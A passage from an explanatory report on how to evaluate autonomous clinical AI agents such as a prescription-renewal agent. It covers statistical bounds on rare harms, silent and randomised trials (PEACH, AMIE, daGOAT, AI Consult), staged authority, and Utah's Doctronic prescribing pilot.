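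Patients all use the same agent, so one fault can affect many of them. A doctor who misreads kidney results endangers only that doctor's patients. But if a large laboratory renames its creatinine test and the agent keeps finding the last result under the old name, every patient whose kidneys have worsened since the change could get the wrong dose, and each prescription renewal would look normal.

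A trial can have almost no chance of detecting such a fault. For example, an agent that handles 100,000 renewals a year might usually harm nobody, but have a 1% chance each year of developing a shared fault that harms 1,000 patients. On average it would harm ten patients a year, the same as an agent that makes scattered harmful errors in 1 renewal in 10,000. A trial of 30,000 patients that found no harm would be good evidence against the scattered errors but almost no evidence about the shared fault, because all 30,000 patients would probably have their renewals handled during a few months when the fault had not occurred.

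Using several models might not solve the problem, because they can have the same weakness. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment by Klang and colleagues in which six language models made 1.2 million requests to record systems and often failed to notice that a patient's identity did not match.

A very long run of tests without a failure can even be a reason for suspicion, because it could come from reliable software, from tests that are all easy, or from a checker that misses failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor wants to show that safety software fails at most once in 10,000 uses but has some doubt that the tests are independent. As tests without failures accumulate, the lowest level of confidence that the assessor can justify first rises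 and then falls.

### Different patients and new models

The mix of patients can change the harm rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent seriously harms 1 in 1,000 patients with failing kidneys and 1 in 50,000 others. If 2% of trial patients have failing kidneys, the overall rate is about 1 in 25,000. In a clinic where 20% do, it is about 1 in 4,600.

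Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, examine how much a driverless car's safety record counts in new conditions. In their example, a car has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs. The example keeps the car's software fixed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

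An update to the agent's model weakens the earlier evidence because the new version may fail on cases the old one handled correctly, and average scores can hide these failures. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a mammography AI on the same 117,709 examinations. The old version, which was used in the MASAI trial, gave its highest risk score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, and the new one gave it to 89. But the new version raised 23 cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 that the old version had scored highest.

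Under the strictest approach, the count of cases without serious harm restarts at zero with each new model. The researchers switched AMIE's base model after 50 encounters, so this approach would give an upper bound on the rate of serious harm of about 6% for each model, instead of 3% for both together. A clinic group with 5,000 renewals a month would need six months to collect 30,000 cases, so it would never reach that number if the developer changed the model every three months.

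Starting again from zero is probably too strict for a minor update. Developers can rerun stored cases through the new version and have clinicians examine every decision that changed. This works well for decisions based on records, but less well for interviews, because a new version may ask questions that the original patients never answered.

Restarting the count can also be too lenient when the agent was updated because it harmed someone. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair made no difference. With one harm in n cases, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n for no harms. If the harm occurred in the 1,000th case, a developer who restarted the count would need 30,000 more cases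 without harm to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, while one who kept the failure would need about 46,000 more.

### Getting more from fewer cases

Developers can collect dangerous cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. Suppose the agent can cause serious harm only when a patient's kidney function has crossed the dosing threshold, which happens in 1% of renewals. If evaluators collect 300 such cases and the agent causes no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm in those cases is 1%. The upper bound across all renewals is then 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is the same bound that 30,000 ordinary renewals without serious harm would give. This calculation assumes that serious harm cannot occur in any other renewals, and the selected cases give no information about dangers that nobody thought to include.

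Kaur makes a similar argument for skilled attempts to make a system fail. If an attempt succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a passive test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. But evaluators have to know both percentages. They can estimate the first by trying the method on a system with a known fault, which developers seldom report doing.

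Evaluators can also count errors that could have caused harm but did not, because these near misses are much more common than injuries. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of test cases, depending on the model. Even at 2.9%, evaluators who tested 100 cases would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

A count of injuries can miss much of the harmful advice that clinicians act on. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where an AI system that advised clinicians made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The clinicians fully or partly followed 59% of these recommendations, but follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. A study that recorded only injuries would have reported zero, although clinicians had acted on harmful advice in nearly 5% of encounters.

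Near misses give an early warning, but researchers cannot use them to estimate the rate of serious harm without knowing how many occur for each injury. An autonomous agent will probably have fewer near misses per injury, because it has no clinician to reject the other 41% of harmful advice. The renewal agent's log should also separate unsafe renewals from unnecessary refusals. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to overconfident claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

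Pooling data from several clinics is the quickest way to reach large numbers. Thirty clinics with 1,000 renewals each can supply 30,000 cases if they use the same version of the agent and look for harm in the same way. For faults that arise from a clinic's own set-up, such as a broken link to its laboratory, the sample size is only 30, the number of clinics. If none of them has such a fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of clinics that have one.

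Developers may also have good reasons to expect a low rate of serious harm before the trial starts, such as software that blocks any dose outside the range on the drug's label. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use all such information, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". Evidence equivalent to 10,000 clean cases would reduce the number still needed from 30,000 to 20,000. It is hard to judge how many cases the evidence is worth, especially for someone who works for the developer.

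### Doctors rarely face the same test

No one expects a newly qualified doctor to complete 30,000 renewals without serious harm. It would also be unfair to compare an agent's upper bound with a doctor's observed error rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for making such comparisons difficult. For example, an agent with no harms in 1,000 cases has an upper bound of 0.3%, which looks worse than the observed rate of 0.2% at a clinic with two harms in 1,000 cases, but the clinic's own upper bound is about 0.6%.

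Direct comparisons of physicians and AI are rare and usually small. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Reviewers found a high potential for harm in 2 of 256 records written by physicians, 5 of 256 by ChatGPT and 8 of 256 by DeepSeek. The difference between the physicians and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. The upper bound on the physicians' rate is about 2.4%, so this study could not have shown that they met a standard of 1 in 10,000 either.

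Low standards for doctors are a reason to measure both groups equally carefully, not to accept a small test of the agent.

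## Testing in live care: silent trials and trials with patients

The fifth premise is that patients fare no worse with the agent than without it. Graded answers, logs and simulated patients cannot test this, because nobody's care depends on them. Researchers usually start with a silent trial, in which they run the system on real cases without letting its decisions affect care. They then let the decisions affect care and follow the patients.

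### How a silent trial works

A clinic that wanted to run the blood-thinner agent silently could proceed like this:

1. The clinic fixes the version of the agent and lets it read the live record system but not write to it. Any order the agent tries to send goes to a log.
2. When a patient asks for a renewal, the agent works from the record as it stands at that moment. A later note could give away what the clinician decided.
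3. The clinician handles the request as usual, without seeing the agent's decision.
4. Reviewers who do not know which decision was the agent's examine every case in which the two differ, and a random sample of those in which they agree.
5. The clinic follows the patients to find out who bled, had a stroke or ran out of tablets.

A silent trial can expose problems that a test record system leaves out, such as a creatinine result that arrives as a scanned letter. It also uses the clinic's real mix of patients, so evaluators don't have to estimate how many have failing kidneys.

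The clinic needs a rule for when to tell clinicians what the agent has found during a silent trial. If the agent detects that a patient's creatinine has crossed the dosing threshold and the clinician has just renewed the full dose, saying nothing would put the patient at risk for the sake of the study. Someone outside the care team could check such cases daily and warn the clinician, and the study would still use the clinician's original decision in its comparison.

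### PEACH in Singapore

A clinic at Singapore General Hospital assesses about 120 patients a day before surgery, using 35 local protocols that run to more than 400 pages. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave shortened versions of these protocols to PEACH, a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five nurses and five junior doctors first made their decisions as usual, asking a senior doctor when necessary. They then pasted a question and the patient's details into PEACH and read its answer.

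The staff asked PEACH 80 questions, and it answered 78 correctly (97.5%). The study's "240 real-world clinical iterations" count each of these questions three times, because the researchers later asked PEACH the same questions twice more. It answered correctly in 232 of the 240.

PEACH got one question wrong every time. It advised stopping empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of three, which risks a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for this family of drugs but named only dapagliflozin as an example. When the researchers added empagliflozin to the protocol, PEACH answered correctly, and its reported accuracy rose to 97.9%.

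Finding that gap before it affected a patient is a good result for a silent trial. The 97.9% is less useful, because it comes from the same questions the researchers had used to find the fault. Ke and colleagues also report that it is significantly better than 95%, but their calculation counts the 240 answers to 80 questions as separate cases. A system that was right 95% of the time would get at least 78 of 80 questions right in about 23% of such tests, so the first run does not show that PEACH is right more than 95% of the time.

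The staff also chose what to ask. More than half of the questions (46) were general, and only 12 were about how to manage a patient. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a similar problem with SCM Navigator, a tool that picks out surgical patients who need shared care from other physicians. The tool handled 6,193 cases, but physicians gave feedback on only 1,077 (17%). Its sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.74 apply only to those cases, and the physicians were not blinded to the tool's recommendation. Reviewers in a silent trial should therefore draw their own random sample.

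A randomised crossover trial has since tested PEACH with 14 physicians, who worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Calibrated Reliance* reports that PEACH did not significantly reduce overall documentation time. In 26 of the 272 encounters, a physician had PEACH available but did not use it, and the analysis moved these encounters to the group without PEACH. Physicians may skip a tool when a case is unusually easy or the clinic unusually busy, so moving such cases can undo the balance that randomisation created. The usual remedy, intention-to-treat analysis, keeps every case in its randomly assigned group.

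### What nobody learns while the agent is silent

Follow-up provides the most evidence about the agent in cases where using it would have changed nothing, because the clinician made the same decision. Suppose the blood-thinner agent and the clinicians agree on 940 of 1,000 renewal requests. What happens to those patients is evidence about the agent's decisions as well as the clinicians'. In the other 60 cases, the patient gets the clinician's decision. If the agent would have renewed a prescription that the clinician stopped, nobody finds out whether the patient would have bled.

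Reviewers can still judge which of the two decisions looks better in each of those 60 cases, but this is output review again, with the same disagreements between physicians and the same missing facts.

Silent trials are even less informative for an agent that interviews patients, because the agent cannot ask anyone its questions. It can use an answer if the clinician happens to ask the same question. But if the agent would have asked about black stools and the clinician did not, the agent can take the case no further. PEACH avoided this problem only because staff had already collected the information and chosen what to paste in.

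*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record real consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda and use the transcripts to judge whether language models could help. The patients' words will be real, which is an advantage over simulation, but they will be answers to the health workers' questions, so the transcripts will not show how patients would answer a model's questions.

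Silent trials are better suited to decisions that depend mainly on records, including some decisions to escalate. In *AI is already in the theatre of war*, Prigg, Robinson and colleagues (2026) propose a silent stage for chatbots that advise doctors in war zones. They would count critical errors per 100 interactions and compare the chatbot's triggers for escalation with clinicians' judgement. They would set the acceptable levels in advance.

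### AMIE with 100 patients in Boston

Researchers can learn how patients respond to a system by letting it talk to them but not treat them. Brodeur and colleagues tested Google's AMIE this way at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their complaint and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Their clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it.

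A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and could stop it if there was a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, if the chat caused distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. No chat had to be stopped. The physician added something on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come.

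The patients were a selected group. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to see a clinician. The study excluded:

- pregnant patients and those with a mental health complaint
- anyone whom clinic staff had judged to need emergency care
- people under 18, and those whose main language was not English
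- people with more than one main complaint
- people who had only a mobile phone to chat on

Participants were also younger than the practice's other urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

Two patients had to drop out during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem rather than the complaint in their chart. This is ordinary in a clinic, but it happens with a simulated patient only if someone writes it into the case file.

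Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts and decided on a final diagnosis for each patient. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). AMIE ranked it in the top three in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%).

These figures depend on the clinicians' judgment more than they appear to. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and for many of these patients the reference standard was the clinician's presumed diagnosis, often made after reading AMIE's list. In the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, AMIE was somewhat less accurate, although its accuracy remained high.

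Physicians also rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without being told which was which. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). Brodeur and colleagues point out that the clinicians could examine the patient and read the health record, while AMIE had only the chat. But the clinicians also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison does not show how they would have done without it.

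The study had no control arm, so it cannot show whether the chats made patients better or worse off. The chats did seem to affect care. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the transcript or summary, the clinician thought AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did.

It is also unclear how AMIE would handle an emergency, because no patient in the study had one. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful. They rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Nobody carried out AMIE's treatment plans, so the only evidence that they were safe comes from reviewers who read them.

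### daGOAT: prescribing subject to a veto

An algorithm called daGOAT has gone further and prescribed a drug, ruxolitinib, to patients in Tianjin who had received blood stem cells from a half-matched donor. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) call the algorithm a "conditional autonomous AI agent" in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*. Ruxolitinib suppresses the immune system and may prevent graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. But doctors may have to reduce the dose or stop the drug if the patient's white blood cell count falls too low.

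daGOAT is not a language model. It calculates a risk score that changes as new measurements arrive. In simplified form, the version in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* is

φ(t) = ρ(z) + Σ θₖ(xₖ(τ), τ)

Here φ(t) is the patient's score on day t for the risk of severe disease in the next 14 days, and ρ(z) is the contribution of facts known around the time of the transplant. Each θₖ is the contribution of one measurement, such as a blood count, whose value on day τ is xₖ. The sum covers the latest 14 days. Because θₖ also depends on the day, the same blood count can contribute more to the score at one stage of recovery than at another.

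The score determined each patient's dose of ruxolitinib. Veeva's *Prevention of severe acute graft versus host disease in adult patients*, a copy of the trial's registration, specifies 5 milligrams twice a day for patients at high risk. BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* lists 2.5 milligrams twice a day for moderate risk and the usual preventive treatment for low risk. Physicians could change or decline any prescription.

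*Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026) reports that most physicians and patients agreed to let the algorithm prescribe. Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial, argue that the algorithm helped experts with a decision involving more than 140 changing variables, more than anyone can weigh consciously. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, adds that compliance was high.

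High compliance could mean that the prescriptions were good, or that physicians accepted them too readily. The trial had a single group with a planned size of 115 patients. It had no comparison group of similar patients whose physicians prescribed alone, so it could not separate these explanations by comparing outcomes. A comparison with earlier patients could mislead, since transplant care changes over time. Because physicians could veto prescriptions, the results also reflect their decisions as well as the algorithm's.

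LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (*The Clinician's Veto*, 2026) know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. An agent that renews apixaban would have an easier calculation, but its patients would be much less protected from its mistakes. Transplant patients have frequent blood tests and see specialists often, while a patient renewing apixaban may not see anyone for months.

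### Autonomous eye screening

Screening for diabetic eye disease has the longest record of trials in which AI systems act without a clinician's approval. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no diagnosis.

Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. Staff at ten US primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and a specialist reading centre provided the reference standard, using more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people the researchers could fully analyse, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded thresholds the researchers had set beforehand, and the FDA authorised the system that year.

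That trial measured accuracy, not whether anyone kept their sight. Later randomised trials of autonomous screening looked at what happened after the test:

- In the ACCESS trial in the US, 164 young people with diabetes either had an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or received a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second.
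- In Rwanda, the RAIDERS trial randomised 275 people who needed a referral. About 52% of those who got an immediate AI result went to the eye clinic, compared with 40% of those who waited several days for a human grader's report.
- In Bangladesh, researchers randomised clinic days. On days when AI results decided which patients with diabetes the specialists saw, the specialists completed 1.59 patient encounters an hour instead of 1.14.

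Much of the result in ACCESS probably came from having a camera in the clinic. A human grader reading the same photographs remotely might have achieved a similar completion rate. The Rwandan trial is better evidence for autonomy because everyone had photographs taken, and the main difference was how soon they heard the result.

None of these trials used loss of vision as its main outcome. This is less of a gap than it would be for most agents, because doctors know that finding and treating diabetic eye disease early prevents blindness. IDx-DR also takes only one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a trial can cover most of what it does. A trial would cover less of what a renewal agent does, because the agent can ask many questions and take its steps in many orders.

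### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest trials of a language model in routine care tested AI Consult, a tool that only advises clinicians. Penda Health uses it in its clinics in and around Nairobi, which rely mainly on clinical officers with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for an optional warning. A red warning opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. Patients never see the tool.

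In a first study, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Several of them worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians looked for errors in the visit records, with these results:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
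|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when Penda phoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those whose clinician had worked without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinician had worked with it. The difference was not statistically significant.

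*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the randomised trial that followed. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show a benefit. Independent reviewers found no sign of harm.

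The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours it. The adjusted interval almost rules out an increase of more than 8% in the odds of treatment failure, but the interval from the raw counts would run from about 0.81 to 1.43, even before allowing for patients sharing the same officer. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the tool did not worsen outcomes only if the adjustment was right.

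Even a clear result would have limited relevance to an autonomous agent. The trial compared officers using the tool with officers working alone, and the officers could reject harmful advice. It did not test what would happen if the tool treated patients on its own.

### Choosing a design

These studies used different designs, and a clinic group testing the blood-thinner agent would have much the same choice:

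| Design | How it would work for the agent | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-arm | Every patient who agrees uses the agent | Whether people can use it, and its more common faults | Nobody knows how the patients would have fared without it |
| Individually randomised | Chance decides who handles each patient's renewals | Whether patients do better or worse with the agent | The agent may also affect the comparison group, for instance by freeing staff time |
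| Cluster randomised | Chance assigns whole clinics or clinicians | The same, with less spill-over between groups | It needs more patients, and a few unusual clinics can distort the result |
| Stepped-wedge | All clinics start with usual care and switch to the agent in random order | How outcomes change as clinics switch | Anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the agent |

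Penda had good reason to randomise officers instead of patients. In the first study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, which suggests that they were learning from it. If each officer had used the tool for only half of their patients, the other half would probably have benefited too, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect. However, randomising officers requires a larger trial, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

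An autonomous agent causes less of this kind of spill-over because no clinician sees its advice on each case. Randomising individual patients is therefore more practical for a renewal agent than for AI Consult. Clinics might still prefer to randomise clusters if the agent changes how they work, for example by leaving pharmacists with only the difficult renewals.

A stepped-wedge trial suits a clinic group that has already decided to introduce the agent everywhere, because every clinic eventually gets it. However, patients treated with the agent are mostly seen later in the trial than those treated without it. Researchers can adjust for seasons and other trends that affect all clinics alike. An update to the agent partway through the trial is harder to handle because it changes what they are testing.

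Two guidelines list the details researchers should report so that readers can judge such problems. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care. Researchers should report how the system and its users changed during the study, how often users followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard guideline for reports of randomised trials, including the version of the system, how it obtained its data, what happened when data were missing or poor, and how its output affected decisions.

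Both guidelines are meant to ensure that studies report details such as AMIE's change of base model after 50 chats. But a study can follow both fully and still have no control group. Neither guideline was written for agents, so a trial of the renewal agent should also publish which actions the agent could take alone, how often it escalated, and a sample of its trajectories.

### Patient outcomes or better decisions?

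Researchers disagree about what such trials should mainly measure. According to the Penda trial's abstract, AI Consult was safe but did not reduce treatment failure. One of the universities behind the trial titled its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Both statements fit the results. Reviewers who did not know which officers had used the tool found that those who used it had more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans, according to epocrates.

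Process measures such as these are useful because they respond quickly and occur often. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large improvement in decisions may barely change the number of treatment failures. With about 4,700 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, the Penda trial could reliably detect a drop in that rate only if it was close to half or more.

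A short follow-up can also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a clinician, Njeri, would have sent home if AI Consult had not prompted her to look further. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. If Njeri had missed the illness, the trial might not have counted the case as a treatment failure within 14 days. This is one clinician's account, and the trial cannot show how many such children there were.

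The main objection to process measures is that they can improve when the notes get better but the care does not. AI Consult reads what the officer types and warns about missing information, and the reviewers then judge the visit largely from those notes. An officer who already asked about coughs but did not record the answers could appear to improve just by recording them. The 32% fall in history-taking errors, the largest in Korom and colleagues' study, is the result most open to this explanation. Grading by GPT-4.1 showed larger benefits than grading by physicians, with 22% fewer treatment errors rather than 13%. Self-preference may explain part of the gap, since the closely related GPT-4o had helped with the notes.

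Researchers can use process measures that do not depend on the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient and then revise it, if they wished, after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and assessed the plans without knowing which had been revised. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided another check. These methods do not measure whether patients recover, but a physician who has seen the patient can notice something missing from the record.

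Outcome measures also have weaknesses when they combine different events. The Penda trial counted several kinds of treatment failure together. Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, argue against this for drugs that control heart rhythm, because patients can stop a drug, suffer side effects or find that it does not work, each of which calls for a different response. The same applies to blood thinners, since an agent can reduce strokes while increasing bleeds.

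How far process measures can replace outcomes depends on how well researchers understand the link between them. For eye screening, the link is strong enough that accuracy and attendance are reasonable main endpoints. It is also fairly strong for giving apixaban at the labeled dose, since the label is based on trials with patients. It is much weaker for the way an agent works as a whole, including how it questions people, when it refuses a renewal and what patients do after a refusal.

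The evidence needed also depends on whether a clinician remains in charge. If an advisory tool improves decisions and does no visible harm, a clinic could reasonably adopt it without proof that patients recover more often. An autonomous agent removes the safeguard of a clinician's oversight, so its developer should have to show that patients do no worse without it. For the renewal agent, this means a randomised comparison with usual care that counts major bleeds, strokes and lapses in treatment separately. Wrong doses and missed questions would be useful secondary measures, because they would show up months before there were enough bleeds to compare.

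## Granting authority in stages, and the Utah prescription pilot

A randomised comparison with usual care needs thousands of patients, and somebody has to decide what the agent may do until the results are in. One approach, staged authority, starts with a clinician approving everything the agent does and lets it do more alone only as evidence from this supervised work accumulates. Unlike in a silent trial, the agent talks to patients and its approved decisions take effect, so supervisors can see how patients answer its questions.

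### The model of medical training

Doctors gain authority in much the same way. In the US they pass national examinations, treat patients under supervision as residents, and need a licence from a state board to practise independently. During residency, supervisors allow more independence one task at a time, so a resident may renew prescriptions alone long before she may run an intensive care unit at night.

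Other professions have narrower licences. According to a May 2026 memorandum from the Utah Department of Commerce, a pharmacist in Utah may give an emergency refill of a patient's current medication without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. This limited authority is probably a better model for a renewal agent than a doctor's licence, which covers the whole of medicine.

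Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for clinical AI. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that he does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". In an article for the journal Health Affairs, summarised in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians, so healthcare needs common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. He writes that medicine standardised its own training to protect patients from "uneven training and unproven practitioners".

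Utah is considering a version of this. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board, outlines a licence in which the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other three long-term options on the slides are to keep AI under a physician's oversight, to require clinical trials, and to supervise each model throughout its life.

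The examination adds little as a test of safety because it is output review. The residency adds more because it uses real patients and records, and a clinician can stop a bad decision before it reaches anyone.

### A rule for moving up

Supervisors judge a resident partly by instinct, but an agent handles enough cases for a numerical rule. A simple one uses the correction rate, the share of the agent's decisions that supervising clinicians change. Suppose they review its decisions in successive windows of 100, and cₖ is the number they correct in window k:

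- The agent moves up a stage if cₖ ≤ 2 in three successive windows.
- It moves down a stage if cₖ > 5 in any window.

The binomial distribution gives the chance that an agent with a given correction rate passes. The last column assumes that an agent at the lowest stage can keep trying until it passes.

| Long-run correction rate | Chance of passing one window | Chance of passing three in a row | Average number of cases before it moves up |
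|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 78% | 350 |
| 2% | 68% | 31% | 690 |
| 3% | 42% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.2% | 68,000 |

The rule keeps out an agent that needs correcting 5% of the time. But if nobody limits the number of attempts, an agent that needs correcting 3% of the time, which is still worse than the rule is meant to allow, will pass after about 2,200 cases on average. A busy clinic group could handle that many cases in two weeks. Supervisors could prevent this by capping the attempts or by counting the failed windows too.

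A harder problem is that the rule measures how often clinicians correct the agent, and they can miss errors just as a grading panel can. Clinicians who come to trust the agent may also check less carefully, so the correction rate can fall even if the agent has not improved. Planted errors would help supervisors tell whether a lower rate reflects a better agent or less careful checking.

The rule also needs to account for severity. It would be sensible to end the run whenever the agent tries to renew apixaban for someone who is bleeding, however few other corrections there are. The count should also be separate for each kind of drug, or an agent could be given more authority based on 300 requests that were nearly all for allergy tablets and blood pressure pills. Even 300 perfect decisions about blood thinners would be too few to rule out rare serious harm.

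### How an agent differs from a trainee

Unlike promoting a resident, promoting an agent gives more authority to every copy of it, which multiplies the effect of any blind spot. However, every case that clinicians supervise at any clinic is also evidence about all the copies running the same version in similar conditions, whereas one resident's supervised cases are no evidence about the next resident. When clinicians find a fault, the developer can correct it in every copy at once.

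The analogy with doctors fits updates less well, because a new model can lose skills that the old one had, whereas a doctor who takes a course on diabetes does not forget how to dose apixaban. A licence for an agent would therefore have to specify the model version, and a change of model should return the agent to supervised work for at least a few windows.

An agent's skills may also generalise less well than a doctor's. Examiners can test a doctor with a few hundred questions because people who answer them correctly usually have many other, untested abilities. That inference is weaker for AI. MIRA-v2, for example, did well on emergency cases overall but recognised only slightly more than half of the pneumonias, which would be unusual for a doctor who did as well overall.

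Doctronic's evaluation of its AI before the Utah pilot relied on this kind of inference. It compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and the top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and that they impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But diagnosing a new complaint differs from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous. A doctor who did the first well could almost certainly learn the second, but an AI system's ability to do the second has to be tested, and Utah's pilot began to do this.

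### What Utah allowed

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the terms of Utah's prescription pilot. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025 under the state's regulatory sandbox, which can waive certain rules for a limited, monitored trial. Doctronic's AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

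The company argues that the pilot would improve access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and patients who cannot get a renewal in time may go without their medicine.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, although other accounts give 190 or 191. Most are for common conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, depression and allergies, and some are vitamins. Five reduce clotting: apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor and aspirin. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before the launch, doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the list and had several more drugs removed.

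The exclusion for laboratory monitoring still allows some drugs that involve lab tests. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, which the state's memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter. It also includes chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the memorandum proposes requiring blood tests for patients who take it.

A renewal proceeds in five steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies the patient's identity.
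2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
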